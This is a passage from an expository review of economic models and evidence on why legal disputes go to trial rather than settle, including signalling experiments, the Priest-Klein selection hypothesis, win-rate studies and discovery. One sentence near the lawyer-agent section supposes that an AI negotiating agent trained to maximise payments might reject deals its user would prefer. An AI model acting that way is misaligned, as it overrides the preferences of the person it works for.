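A party might make its claim believable by staking money on it. Guerra, Lavie and Turrini (2025), in *Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining*, tested this with 2,041 people in Britain, each of whom played 12 rounds against a computer program. In a dispute over a defective phone, the seller was the defendant and knew whether the defect was worth 150 points or 50. The buyer knew only that 150 was twice as likely as 50. The seller made one offer. If the buyer refused it, the case went to trial, where the seller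 had to pay the full value of the defect and each side lost 30 points in costs. In some groups, the seller could also pledge to give a research fund an amount equal to the defect's value if the case went to trial. The pledge would cost a seller with a weak case (a defect worth 150) three times as much as a seller with a strong one, so making it should signal a strong case.

In theory, a seller with a strong case offers 20, which is what the buyer would get from a trial after costs, and a seller with a weak case offers 120. Buyers should accept the low offer 38% of the time without a pledge and 68% with one, but they accepted it only 14% and 19% of the time. Sellers with strong cases made the pledge more often than those with weak cases, as predicted, but the difference was small (32% against 24%).

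When sellers could have made a pledge but didn't, buyers also became less likely to accept offers of 120, accepting 86% of them instead of 92%. Guerra and colleagues conclude that pledges reduce trials. But two thirds of offers were high ones, so the share of all offers that buyers accepted fell slightly, from about 66% to 64%. The experiment supports the idea that people infer hidden information from offers, but it gives little reason to expect a costly signal to increase settlements overall.

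### Is the final offer an artificial assumption?

Real negotiators make offers and counter-offers for months, while the standard models allow one offer and one reply. Daughety and Reinganum answer that any negotiation with a deadline ends in a last offer that the other side must accept or refuse. Lawsuits have deadlines because courts set trial dates to keep defendants from delaying. This explains why there is a last offer but not who makes it, which matters a great deal.

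In the screening example with chances between 30% and 70%, a payment of 40 would be acceptable to everyone. Even the defendant with the strongest defence would pay it, and the plaintiff expects only 40 from taking every case to trial. Trials happen because a plaintiff who can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand gets 45 on average by demanding 60. A different procedure could in principle avoid all of them.

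With a wider range, no procedure can settle every case. Suppose the plaintiff's chances of winning run from 20% to 80%. The defendant with the strongest defence will pay at most 30, while a plaintiff who knows only the average still expects 40 from a trial. A mediator can't charge strong defendants 30 and the others more, because every defendant would then claim to be strong. For all cases to settle, all defendants would have to pay the same amount, and no amount is acceptable to everyone. In general, voluntary bargaining can settle every case only if the average expected verdict exceeds the lowest by no more than the combined costs of trial.

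The same style of argument gives predictions about bargaining without fixed rules, which *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information* (Camerer, Nave and Smith, 2018) tested. The experiment paired 110 students to divide sums of $1 to $6, all equally likely, over 120 rounds. Only one member of each pair knew the sum. Both could change their offers freely for ten seconds, and if they hadn't agreed by then, neither got anything. A player who knows the sum is large gains by pretending it is small. Under any procedure, only a higher risk of failure when the claimed sum is small can deter this, so deals should become more common as the sum grows.

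As predicted, pairs agreed more often when more money was at stake, with agreement rates of 42% over $1, 54% over $3 and 81% over $6. The rate rose by about 9 percentage points per extra dollar, less than the predicted minimum of 14. Both tested versions of the theory also predicted that pairs would always agree over $6, but 19% of those rounds ended without a deal. The ten-second limit may explain part of that, since more than half of all deals came in the last two seconds.

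Free communication does seem to help people reach agreement. In a review of earlier experiments with two-sided private information, Camerer and colleagues report that people who could talk face to face or exchange messages disagreed less often than theory predicts. When each side could make only a single offer, disagreements were more common and the theory predicted behavior well. The objection therefore has some merit, because models with one final offer probably overstate how often people who can talk will fail to settle.

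### Threats the plaintiff would not carry out

Both standard models assume that a plaintiff will go to trial if the defendant refuses its demand. This is reasonable if even the weakest claim is worth more than it costs to try. Otherwise, a refusal may persuade the plaintiff that its claim is weak and it should give up.

Barry Nalebuff showed in 1987 that plaintiffs may have to demand more to make their threat of trial believable. Suppose the plaintiff's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 40%, the stakes are 100, and a trial costs the plaintiff 15 and the defendant 5. Bebchuk's formula gives a demand of 25, which defendants should refuse if the chance is below 20%. But those claims are worth only 10 on average, less than the 15 it would cost to try them, so the plaintiff would drop them. Defendants who foresee this will refuse even when the claim is strong. The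 plaintiff therefore has to demand 35. Defendants then refuse if the chance is below 30%, and the refused claims are worth 15 on average, just enough to cover the plaintiff's trial costs. Three quarters of the cases go to trial, instead of the half implied by Bebchuk's formula.

Bebchuk argued in 1996 that a plaintiff can profit from a claim worth less than it costs to litigate if the plaintiff pays those costs in stages. A claim worth 60 that costs 80 to try isn't worth bringing if the plaintiff must pay the full amount at once. But after spending the first 40, the plaintiff would rationally spend the other 40 to win 60, so the defendant may settle to avoid the trial. Schwartz and Wickelgren dispute this in *Advantage Defendant* (2007), arguing that costs already paid make weak defences credible but not weak suits.

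Such claims are a more serious problem for the signalling model, because a plaintiff who would drop its case loses nothing when the defendant refuses an inflated demand. In theory, refusals then no longer deter bluffing, and plaintiffs stop making honest demands. *Litigation with negative expected value suits* (Deck, Pecorino and Solomon, 2022) tested this in the laboratory and found that honest demands persisted and disputes became no more frequent. One reason may be that the players dropped their losing claims only about three quarters of the time and pursued the rest at a loss, which made their threats more credible than the theory assumed.

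## The view that trials happen even when both sides know the odds

Two parties may know the stakes, the costs and the plaintiff's exact chance of winning, and still go to an expensive trial. The defendant may profit from delay, or one side may want something only a court can give it. The lawyers negotiating for each side may also have interests of their own.

### Why a defendant would stall

Hubbard models a dispute in two stages. Before any lawsuit, the plaintiff and defendant take turns making offers at no cost. The plaintiff goes first and can file suit on any of its turns instead of making an offer. If the deadline for suing passes before it files, the claim is worth nothing. After the plaintiff files, the two sides keep making offers, but both pay legal costs until they settle or reach trial.

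In the running example, suppose the parties would settle for 60 as soon as the plaintiff filed, and filing costs the plaintiff 2. Suing is then worth 58 to the plaintiff, so any payment between 58 and 60 before the suit would leave both sides better off. But suppose each offer takes a month and money loses 1% of its value each month. If the plaintiff asks for 58, the defendant can refuse and offer 57.4 a month later. The plaintiff would accept, because refusing and suing a month after that would be worth no more. The defendant can foresee this, so it will pay at most about 56.9 today. The plaintiff therefore does better by suing at once and settling for 60.

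In the model, the plaintiff sues because the defendant could stall, although the defendant never does. Both would gain if the defendant could commit to not stalling. Once the plaintiff files, the court sets a trial date, so dragging out the talks no longer postpones payment.

The result depends on who moves first. If the defendant does, it offers 57.4 and the plaintiff accepts. Hubbard argues that a plaintiff naturally moves first, because a claim matters only once someone asserts it. The result also requires that stalling cost the defendant little. If slow talks cost the defendant about 1.2 a month more than the plaintiff, perhaps in lost reputation, the two would settle without a suit. The model therefore predicts more early settlements between parties who deal with each other often, and more lawsuits between strangers. It also predicts that plaintiffs who are short of cash will sue sooner,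 because waiting costs them more.

This theory explains why people file lawsuits but not why they go to trial, since every suit in the model settles as soon as the plaintiff files it. In the version about war, an attacker pays to mobilise and invade, and the two states then make peace immediately. Slantchev's *The Power to Hurt* (2003) goes further and treats war itself as a costly form of bargaining. In that model, fully informed states may fight even though fighting benefits neither and some agreements would leave both better off than the one they finally reach. Such models may be most useful for long wars. Hubbard cites Fearon's later observation that after a few years of fighting, each side usually has an accurate view of the other's strength.

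Hubbard's main evidence comes from debt collection. When the US government sues to recover student loans or overpaid benefits, 48% of cases end in a default judgment, compared with 3% of other federal cases. In Taiwan, about 41% of lawsuits over loans and debts end this way, four times the rate for other cases. These debtors contest neither the debt nor the amount, so the lawsuits can't be explained by optimism about the verdict or hidden evidence about the claim. Stalling could explain them, because it lets debtors keep the money for longer. Hubbard concedes that creditors may not know which debtors are able to pay, so private information could still be part of the explanation. A debtor with no money might ignore both the demand and the lawsuit.

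If delay is the problem, courts could reduce the gain from it by adding interest to the verdict for the time the plaintiff waited. Gilson and Mnookin (1994), in *Disputing Through Agents*, describe what happened in New York when that interest was too low. The legal rate never exceeded 6% during the 1970s, while market rates reached 21.5% by the end of 1980. At those rates, a defendant who owed 100 could make 15.5 by keeping the money for a year, which is more than a trial costs it in the running example. New contract cases in Manhattan's federal court rose from about 391 a year in the 1960s to 1,272 a year between 1973 and 1979. Interest can't explain the whole increase, though, because contract filings across the country were still far above their old level in 1986, after rates had fallen.

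Even full interest might not end stalling. If the defendant's trial costs were 30 instead of 10, the parties would settle for 70 after filing. Interest would protect the 60 that comes from the expected verdict, but delay would still reduce the value of the other 10, which the plaintiff gets because a trial would be so expensive for the defendant.

If Hubbard is right, interest rules should affect how many disputes settle before a lawsuit, and firm trial dates should discourage stalling once a suit is filed, even if neither changes what the parties know. A better forecast of the verdict would not help, because both sides in the model already have a perfect one.

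### When negotiating costs too much

Fully informed parties could also go to trial. Anderlini, Felli and Immordino (2019), in *Costly Pretrial Agreements*, point out that each side has to spend time and money preparing for talks before it knows what they will bring. In their example, the expected verdict is 100, a trial costs each side 20, and preparing to negotiate costs each side 10. If the two are equally strong bargainers, they settle for 100, and the plaintiff keeps 90 after preparation costs, compared with 80 after a trial. But a plaintiff who bargains weakly and could capture only a tenth of the 40 saved by avoiding trial would settle for 84 and keep 74. That plaintiff skips the talks, and the parties spend 40 on a trial instead of 20 on a settlement.

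This trial happens only because the defendant has no way to share the plaintiff's preparation costs in advance. Settling would save the defendant 26, so it would willingly pay part of those costs. Cheaper preparation would also prevent the trial, since even the weak bargainer would negotiate if preparing cost it less than 4. A shared forecast might therefore help indirectly, by saving each side the work of valuing the case. If this explanation is right, cheaper preparation should lead to more settlements even when the parties' estimates do not change.

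### Stakes beyond the case

A defendant that expects more claims like this one has to consider how a verdict would affect them. Suppose winning this case would save it 50 by discouraging later claims, and losing would cost it a further 20 by encouraging them. The plaintiff cares only about its own case, and both sides agree on its chance of winning.

| Plaintiff's chance of winning | Least the plaintiff will accept | Most the defendant will pay, ignoring later claims | Most it will pay, counting later claims |
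|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 40 | 11 |
| 60% | 50 | 70 | 62 |
| 80% | 70 | 90 | 96 |

If the plaintiff has a 30% chance of winning, the case goes to trial, because the defendant wants a victory that other claimants will notice and a settlement with this plaintiff can't provide one. At 80%, the defendant is more eager to settle than it would be if precedent didn't matter, because it would probably lose and set a bad precedent. *Revelation and Suppression of Private Information in Settlement Bargaining Models* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2013) describes a model by Yeon-Koo Che and Jong Goo Yi with the same pattern. Che and Yi also assume that plaintiffs have private information about their losses, but the example shows that precedent can cause a trial even without private information.

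Plaintiffs can have wider stakes too. If both sides agree that the plaintiff's chance is *p*, but a win is worth *J*ₚ to the plaintiff and costs the defendant *J*<sub>d</sub>, there is no settlement range when

*p* × (*J*ₚ − *J*<sub>d</sub>) > *C*ₚ + *C*<sub>d</sub>

If the plaintiff has a 60% chance of winning and the two sides' combined costs are 20, a trial happens only if the plaintiff has at least 33 more at stake than the defendant. The plaintiff might have more at stake because the ruling will influence someone else. In a model by Xinyu Hua and Kathryn Spier, which Daughety and Reinganum also describe, a plaintiff faces two defendants in turn, and a large award against one makes the other take more care.

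The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued that parties who are often in court have an advantage because they can "play for rules", which means litigating to shape the rules that will govern later cases. *It's Good to Have the "Haves" on Your Side* (2019) argues that lawyers who handle large groups of similar claims can do this for plaintiffs who will sue only once. Other parties care more about the lawsuit than the ruling. Gilson and Mnookin give the example of a technology company that sues former employees over trade secrets to frighten investors away from the employees' new firm.

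Stakes outside the case can also encourage settlement. A defendant that fears other claims may pay extra to keep the settlement confidential, so that other victims are less likely to learn who harmed them. Daughety and Reinganum find that this secrecy leads to more settlements in the first case and fewer trials overall.

Researchers could test this explanation against the others by checking whether parties refuse payments that match their own forecasts more often when similar claims are waiting. Reactions to past verdicts are weaker evidence. Seth Seabury found that more plaintiffs took less valuable claims to trial after larger awards in similar cases. This suggests that verdicts affect later disputes, but the awards may simply have made the plaintiffs too optimistic. A forecast could replace a trial that someone wants for its precedent only if later claimants and courts treated the forecast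 like a verdict.

### When lawyers bargain for their clients

In the running example, a settlement saves the clients 20, much of which would have gone to their lawyers. Lawyers who charge by the hour may therefore prefer a long fight that both clients would rather avoid. Under other fee arrangements, a lawyer may prefer a settlement that leaves the client worse off than a trial would. Suppose a plaintiff's lawyer takes a third of the proceeds and pays the 10 that a trial costs. Accepting an offer of 45 gives the lawyer 15 and the client 30, whereas a trial would give them 10 and 40 on average. Public Citizen's *The role of repeat players in aggregated litigation* describes a study by Elizabeth Chamblee Burch and Margaret Williams, who found that the same plaintiff and defense lawyers appeared repeatedly across large groups of claims. Their data were limited, but they saw "reason to be concerned"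 that plaintiffs were losing out to their own lawyers and to defendants.

Gilson and Mnookin argue that lawyers could also help clients cooperate. In their example, two parties dispute how to divide 100, and each can either hand over all its evidence or hide whatever would hurt its case. If both hand everything over, a judge awards each 50. If both hide evidence, each spends 15 to uncover some of what the other has hidden, and ends up with 35. If only one hides evidence, it gets 70 and the other gets 15. Each party does better by hiding evidence whatever the other does, so both end up with 35. They could sign an agreement to cooperate, but a judge often couldn't tell whether someone had broken it.

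A lawyer with a valuable reputation for cooperating can solve this problem. Each client chooses a lawyer and then sees whom the other has chosen. A client who has picked a cooperative lawyer can switch to an aggressive one if the other side has hired one, so trying cooperation first carries little risk. Changing lawyers later is expensive. If one lawyer cheats, the opposing lawyer can damage the cheat's reputation by telling other lawyers, without having to prove it in court.

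Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, tested the idea on 86 Harvard law students playing for money. When the students had to keep their first choice, 17.5% chose an agent who always cooperated. When they could switch after meeting an uncooperative opponent, 76.1% did. But the agents followed fixed instructions, so they couldn't be tempted by fees or pressured by clients.

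The lawyers on both sides may prolong a case for the fees, or an important client may push a cooperative lawyer to cheat. Honest lawyers also misread each other. Most say that they cooperate until the other side stops, but if one mistakes a fair objection for an attack and retaliates, the other may retaliate too. Gilson and Mnookin suggest that reputations became harder to build as the profession grew and the same lawyers met less often. Fewer than a dozen American law firms had more than 100 lawyers in 1960, compared with 251 in 1986.

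If settlement depended only on the clients' estimates, it would make no difference whether the lawyers knew each other. *Does Repeat Play Elicit Cooperation?* (Johnston and Waldfogel, 2002) studied about 2,000 federal cases filed in eastern Pennsylvania in 1994. Cases in which the opposing lawyers had met repeatedly ended sooner and were more likely to settle. This fits Gilson and Mnookin's theory, but lawyers who know each other may also be more willing to believe each other about the evidence, which would reduce private information. A cleaner test would change how lawyers are paid while keeping the evidence the same.

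A forecast could help clients check their lawyers' advice, if the clients see it themselves. It could likewise help someone check the advice of an AI agent that negotiates for them. The agent earns no fees, but if its developers trained it to win the largest possible payments, it might turn down deals that its user would prefer. It might also build a reputation more easily than a lawyer, because a single model can negotiate for thousands of users and its opponents can tell each other how it behaved.

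### Where the three views differ

The three explanations of trial make different predictions about who wins in court and about what would bring more settlements.

| | Optimism | Private information | Known odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wins at trial | Closer to an even split, because the parties disagree most about cases that are hard to call | The informed side wins more often than it would if every case were tried | The side with more riding on the verdict tends to win more often |
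| Compulsory disclosure | Little effect if each side reads the evidence in its own favour | More settlements | Little effect, and perhaps another way to delay |
| Making the loser pay both sides' costs | Fewer settlements, because each side expects the other to pay | Fewer settlements if the secret is the chance of winning, but not if it is the size of the losses | No effect on whether a filed case settles in Anderlini and colleagues' model, though it can affect which cases plaintiffs file |
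| A shared forecast | More settlements if both sides trust it | More settlements only if it reflects the hidden facts | Little direct effect |

Cost rules are a poor way to tell whether optimism or private information causes trials, because either can make settlement less likely when the loser pays the winner's legal costs. A better test would be a trusted forecast based only on facts both sides already have, because it should lead to settlement only in disputes that optimism causes.

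## Which disputes reach trial, and what win rates reveal

Court records also provide a test of the three views, because each implies a different pattern of winners at trial. Priest and Klein began this line of research in 1984 with *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. They argued that close cases are the most likely to go to trial, so plaintiffs will tend to win about half of trials whether the law favors them or not.

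### The Priest-Klein model

Priest and Klein placed every dispute on a line according to its facts. In a negligence case, the line might measure how careless the defendant was. A point on the line, the decision standard, separates the cases the defendant would win from those the plaintiff would win. The parties would know the verdict if they knew exactly where their case lay, but each estimates the case's position with a random error that follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). A party whose estimate lies *z* standard deviations on the plaintiff's side of the standard puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at Φ(*z*), the share of the bell curve below *z*.

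A disagreement about the facts therefore matters much more near the standard than far from it. Klerman and Lee illustrate this with a plaintiff and defendant whose estimates are one standard deviation apart. If the plaintiff's estimate is exactly on the standard, the plaintiff puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%, a gap of 34 percentage points. If the plaintiff's estimate is two standard deviations on the losing side, the figures are about 2% and 0.1%, a gap of 2 points. In the running example, a trial requires a gap of more than 20 points, so the parties near the standard would go to court and those far from it would settle.

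*Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) gives the example of a car crash in which the driver is liable if the car was going faster than 30 miles per hour. Each side's estimate of the speed may be wrong by 5. If the true speed was 50, the driver may think it was 45 and the victim 55, but both expect the driver to lose. If the true speed was 30, the driver may think it was 25 and the victim 35, and each expects to win.

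### Why the win rate approaches half

Suppose there are 300 crashes at speeds between 20 and 30 miles per hour and 100 between 30 and 40, and that crashes become steadily rarer as speed rises. For simplicity, suppose also that a crash leads to a trial only if the speed was within a certain margin of the limit. This margin shrinks as the parties' estimates improve.

| Crashes that go to trial | Plaintiffs' win rate if the limit is 30 | Plaintiffs' win rate if the limit is 25 |
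|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 56% |
| Those within 5 mph of the limit | 37.5% | 42% |
| Those within 1 mph of the limit | 47.5% | 48% |

When every crash goes to trial, the win rate depends on how many drivers were speeding. But if only the closest cases go to trial, plaintiffs win almost half of them, because with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour, crashes at 30.5 are almost as common as crashes at 29.5. As the parties' errors shrink towards zero, the win rate approaches 50%, but the number of trials also approaches zero, so nobody can observe the win rate at zero error.

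Klerman and Lee distinguish five hypotheses in Priest and Klein's article, which supported them with graphs and simulations. Rigorous proofs came only three decades later, in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (Lee and Klerman, 2016).

| Hypothesis | Claim | Does it hold in the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Cases that go to trial are not a random sample of disputes | Yes |
| Fifty-percent limit | With equal stakes, plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50% as the parties' errors shrink | Yes |
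| Fifty-percent bias | The win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial | Yes if the parties predict very accurately, otherwise only sometimes |
| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of trials | Yes, as errors shrink |
| No inferences | The win rate at trial reveals nothing about the law or the judges | Generally no |

The crash example shows how the fifty-percent bias hypothesis can fail. With a limit of 25 miles per hour, plaintiffs would win 56% of cases if every crash went to trial, which is 6 points from an even split. If only crashes within 5 miles per hour of the limit go to trial, plaintiffs win 42% of them, which is 8 points from an even split.

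It also shows what is wrong with the no-inferences hypothesis. Suppose legislators cut the speed limit from 30 to 25. If only crashes within 1 mile per hour of the limit go to trial, the win rate barely changes, and a researcher who looked only at trials might conclude that the new law had done nothing. But if crashes within 5 miles per hour go to trial, the win rate rises from 37.5% to 42%, which a researcher with enough cases could detect. Priest and Klein believed that real courts tried only very close cases, because only about 1% of American cases reached trial and they inferred that the other 99% settled. The settlement rate is nearer two thirds, so selection is probably only partial. *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (Klerman and Lee, 2014) argues that win rates can therefore be informative, both in this model and in the standard models of private information.

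The effect of unequal stakes follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose a win is worth 100 to the plaintiff, but a loss would cost the defendant 150 because of the harm to its reputation. If the plaintiff puts its chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%, the plaintiff wants at least 40 and the defendant will pay at most 34, so they go to trial. If the estimates are 84% and 50%, the plaintiff wants at least 74 and the defendant will pay up to 85, so they settle. With equal stakes, both pairs would have gone to trial. Because the defendant has more at stake, it settles the cases it would probably lose and wins most of the trials that remain.

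### What private information implies instead

In the screening model, if defendants are the informed side, those with the strongest defences go to trial even when their cases are one-sided, so trials are not mainly close cases. Hylton (1993), in *Asymmetric Information and the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, concluded that plaintiffs should win less than half of trials in areas of law where defendants are better informed, more than half where plaintiffs are better informed, and half where neither side has the advantage.

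Steven Shavell went further in 1996 and showed that a screening model can produce any win rate. Gelbach's *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate* (2013) also sets out his argument, which needs only two kinds of case. In the earlier example, the plaintiff had an 80% chance of winning in half of all disputes and a 20% chance in the rest. Only the second kind went to trial, so plaintiffs won 20% of trials. If the chances are 90% and 60% instead, the plaintiff does best by demanding 100. Defendants who face the stronger claim pay, the others refuse, and plaintiffs win 60% of trials.

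In that example, plaintiffs win most trials even though defendants are the informed side. Private information makes the informed side win more often than it would if every case went to trial (plaintiffs would then win 75% in this example), but not necessarily more than half the time. Hylton's prediction therefore depends on the makeup of the full set of disputes, which researchers rarely know.

Usually each side knows something about the case. Klerman and colleagues gave both parties an imperfect view of the same facts, as in the crash example, and added an explicit bargaining procedure, which Priest and Klein had left out. In most versions of the model, close cases were still the most likely to go to trial, but the win rate depended on how the parties bargained. If the plaintiff makes a single final offer, it can settle nearly all the cases it would probably lose and those it is almost certain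 to win. It is somewhat likely to win the cases that still go to trial, so its win rate is above 50%. If the defendant makes the final offer, the plaintiff's win rate is below 50%. When both sides submit sealed bids and are equally aggressive, the rate can be exactly 50%.

### Why the models are hard to tell apart

Lee and Klerman point out that Priest and Klein's model has two interpretations. The parties may start with different beliefs about disputes in general, as in the optimism view, or they may share those beliefs but have different private evidence about their own case. The results are very similar either way. A win rate near 50% would therefore be evidence against the view that only one side has private information, but it would not show whether optimism or two-sided private information caused the trials.

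More generally, Gelbach proved that a version of Priest and Klein's model in which stakes and costs vary by case can reproduce the trials and verdicts of any other model in this literature. Suppose two pairs of parties both have estimates of 70% and 40%, but the first pair goes to trial and the second settles. The Landes-Posner-Gould condition can explain both outcomes if the first pair's costs were 20 and the second pair's were 40. A researcher who cannot observe the costs can therefore explain almost any pattern. Gelbach also showed that any win rate is possible even when both sides' beliefs are highly accurate and follow the same distribution.

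He is sceptical of Klerman and Lee's view that win rates can reveal changes in the law. He argues that their conditions are so hard to check that relying on them is little different from assuming that selection isn't a problem. This seems right when researchers have only a win rate, but less so when they also have independent information about the stakes, the costs or the settled cases.

### Evidence from win rates

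Most studies that check whether plaintiffs win half of all trials find that they don't. For example, plaintiffs won about 80% of cases in a large set of Japanese lawsuits over fatal car crashes. So 50% is a poor guess for any particular kind of case. These findings don't refute Priest and Klein, who expected a different rate where stakes were unequal or the parties' errors were large.

A better test is whether win rates are closer to 50% where fewer cases go to trial. *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (Waldfogel, 1993) compared judges and case types in American federal courts. Plaintiffs won close to half of trials where the trial rate was low, around 10%, but win rates varied widely where the trial rate was high. Waldfogel inferred that plaintiffs have more at stake in contract and property-rights cases, while defendants have more at stake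 in cases about injuries and other civil wrongs.

In a 1998 study, Waldfogel found that win rates moved towards 50% as lawsuits progressed. If only one side had private information, win rates should have moved in that side's favor instead. But American parties exchange evidence before trial, so the information may no longer have been private in cases decided late in the process.

Taiwan is a more demanding test because its courts have no American-style exchange of evidence. In *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, Chang and Hubbard (2018) studied 476,709 civil cases there, of which 24% settled. Plaintiffs won something in about 85% of the cases that judges decided. Chang and Hubbard grouped the cases by court, procedure and type of claim. The win rate was about 2 percentage points closer to 50% in groups whose settlement rate was 10 points higher, or about 1 point closer when debt-collection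 cases were excluded. They found no such relationship in disputes over more than $75,000.

Chang and Hubbard interpret these results as support for Priest and Klein and as evidence against models in which only one side has private information. But debtors who ignore a lawsuit could produce the same pattern. They don't settle, and the creditor wins by default, so groups of cases with many such debtors have both low settlement rates and very high win rates. The relationship is weaker without debt cases, which suggests that defaults explain part of the result. They may explain some of the rest too, since about 17% of other cases also ended in default. Chang and Hubbard also compared injury claims, where they expected defendants to have more private information, with contract claims. The win rate for injury claims was further from 50%, as they expected, but the result reversed when they counted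 a partial victory as half a win.

Evidence on unequal stakes is also weak. In 1996, Daniel Kessler, Thomas Meites and Geoffrey Miller compared many kinds of case and found a plaintiff win rate 3.8% lower where defendants had more at stake, but the result was of borderline statistical significance. Private information, disputes over damages and conflicts between lawyers and clients also helped to explain departures from a 50% win rate.

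The best test of the no-inferences hypothesis uses employment discrimination cases. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue reasoned that people who lose their jobs in a recession struggle to find new ones and are therefore more likely to bring weak claims. If selection were as strong as Priest and Klein believed, the win rate at trial would have stayed the same during recessions, but it fell.

### Evidence from settled cases

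Win rates alone cannot show how tried cases differ from settled ones. For that, researchers need to know how strong the settled cases were.

In *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"*, Studdert and Mello (2007) had clinical experts judge the merit of 1,452 closed malpractice claims from five American insurers. Claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for claims that didn't. If half of all claims involved an error, only about 30% of the trials would, and someone who studied only the trials would wrongly conclude that most malpractice claims involve no error.

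Thirteenth-century England provides an even more direct comparison. Victims of crime could prosecute the offender themselves and settle for money. From 1239, judges sent many of the accused to a jury even after a settlement. They could do so without the prosecutor's help because jurors were local men whom the court expected to know the facts. In one case from 1247, Ivo Quarel had wounded a man with a hatchet and framed him as a burglar. The two settled, but the jury convicted Quarel, and he had to promise the king forty marks, about $40,000 in 2011 money.

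Klerman's *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation* compares jury verdicts from 1239 to 1263. Juries found the accused guilty as charged in 82% of settled cases but only 37% of cases that the parties fought to the end. (Klerman and Lee's later review reverses these two figures.) When the prosecutor had dropped the case, juries found the accused innocent 74% of the time. The difference between settled and contested cases was about as large in the first decade, when the new policy would have surprised most people, as later.

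These figures have two main weaknesses. The records lack a verdict for 53% of the settled cases, and jurors may have treated a settlement as a sign of guilt. Klerman argues that the missing verdicts would remove the effect only if they were implausibly different from the recorded ones.

Both studies show that strong claims settle more often, but neither shows why. Unequal stakes could explain the results, because a doctor risks reputation as well as money, and a convicted medieval defendant paid a heavy fine from which the prosecutor gained nothing. But doctors and accused criminals also tend to know more than their accusers about what they did, so private information could explain the results equally well.

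In *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018) found almost no selection in the New York records that Klerman had described, which include settlement amounts. The average settlement was $89,168, and the average court award was $92,534, including the 71% of decisions that gave the plaintiff nothing. The distributions of settlements and awards also looked alike once they allowed for the plaintiffs' overall chance of losing.

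Helland and colleagues explain the similar averages of settlements and trial awards with a model in which the parties disagree only about the size of the damages. The parties' errors and legal costs are both proportional to that size, so a dispute over $1 million is as likely to go to trial as one over $10,000, and trials are a representative sample of all disputes. But the averages could also be similar without a representative sample, because defendants might be better informed in some cases and plaintiffs in others, and the effects could cancel out. Settlements also reflect bargaining power, so they don't directly measure what plaintiffs would have won at trial. Helland and colleagues accept that the standard models, with suitable assumptions, can fit the same data.

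The New York result is therefore a reason to doubt that selection is always large, but not that it exists. Nearly all the other evidence, from malpractice files to medieval juries, shows that tried cases differ from settled ones. Much less evidence supports a general tendency towards a 50% win rate, and researchers have not been able to tell from win rates whether optimism or private information causes most trials.

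### Learning the odds from conflicts that were fought

Past fights can be a misleading guide to the odds of a war, or of a fight between two AI systems, because the record leaves out disputes that ended in a bargain. If rivals fight only when they are evenly matched and otherwise make a deal, challengers will win about half of all fights even if they are usually much weaker than the defenders. Their win rate may also barely change when they acquire better weapons, because the stronger challengers will get what they want without fighting.

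Such an error could make a forecast-based award fail. Suppose the parties in the example with chances of 80% and 20% were fighting instead of suing, and only the defender knew how strong the challenger was. Challengers would win 20% of the fights. A third party that mistook this for the general chance of winning would award every challenger 20 out of 100. But a challenger that doesn't know its own strength expects 40 from fighting, so it would reject the award.

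Better data on each dispute would help only if they included the facts that led some rivals to fight and others to settle. A forecasting model could estimate how settled disputes would have ended, but if it were trained only on disputes that were fought, it could repeat the same selection error.

The most reliable remedy is to learn how some settled disputes would have been decided at trial, as the medieval judges did. But once settling no longer protected defendants from punishment, they became reluctant to settle, and victims brought only a third as many prosecutions. An arbitrator for AI systems could avoid this problem by judging a random sample of settled disputes without enforcing the verdicts.

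## Whether forced disclosure of evidence prevents trials

If private information causes trials, courts might prevent many of them by making each side reveal what it knows. American courts do this through discovery, the pretrial stage in which each side can compel the other to hand over evidence. A plaintiff suing a company can demand its internal emails and require the company and its employees to answer questions under oath, in writing or in person. The company can do the same to the plaintiff. Confidential legal advice is mostly exempt. If a party refuses, the judge can fine it, tell the jury to assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable to it, or in extreme cases decide the lawsuit for the other side.

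The party that receives a request for evidence normally pays for its own search, so a request can cost far more to answer than to write. Under the federal rule that the American Inns of Court reproduces, a lawyer who signs a request certifies that it is not meant to harass, delay or needlessly increase costs.

The federal rules were meant to avoid "trial by ambush" by giving both sides the key facts in advance, according to Open Casebook's *Discovery and Case Management*. Federal trials are rare, but this doesn't prove that forced disclosure leads to settlements. Judges also use the evidence to decide claims without a trial, and the parties might have shown each other the same evidence voluntarily.

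### Why silence can reveal a weak case

In 1981, Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman published versions of an argument which implies that forcing disclosure is often unnecessary. Suppose a defendant's records prove the plaintiff's chance of winning, which is equally likely to be 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 70%. A plaintiff who wins at trial receives 100, and the parties settle for the amount the plaintiff expects to receive on average. If no defendant showed its records, the plaintiff would estimate its chance at 50%, and every defendant would pay 50.

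A defendant with a 30% chance of losing would save 20 by showing its records. Once all such defendants do so, the plaintiff knows that a silent defendant has at least a 40% chance of losing, and its estimate for silent defendants rises to 55%. A defendant at 40% can now save 15 by showing its records. When these defendants do so, the estimate for the rest rises to 60%. Defendants at 50% and then 60% follow, until the plaintiff concludes that any defendant still silent is at 70%. Economists call this process unravelling. If it continues to the end, the plaintiff learns everything without forced disclosure.

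Daughety and Reinganum describe Steven Shavell's 1989 model of lawsuits, in which disclosure is free and only the plaintiff knows its losses. Plaintiffs with large losses prove them and settle for what a trial would have brought them. The defendant would use discovery on plaintiffs who stay silent. Those plaintiffs have smaller losses and would have accepted the defendant's offer anyway, so discovery mainly reduces the amount they receive. Daughety and Reinganum also describe Bruce Hay's 1994 argument that discovery may matter more for giving the court evidence it would not otherwise see.

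### When a strong party stays silent

Unravelling happens only if parties can prove what they disclose. A defendant may know that its main witness will be convincing but have no document that shows this. It can only say so, and a defendant with a poor witness can say the same.

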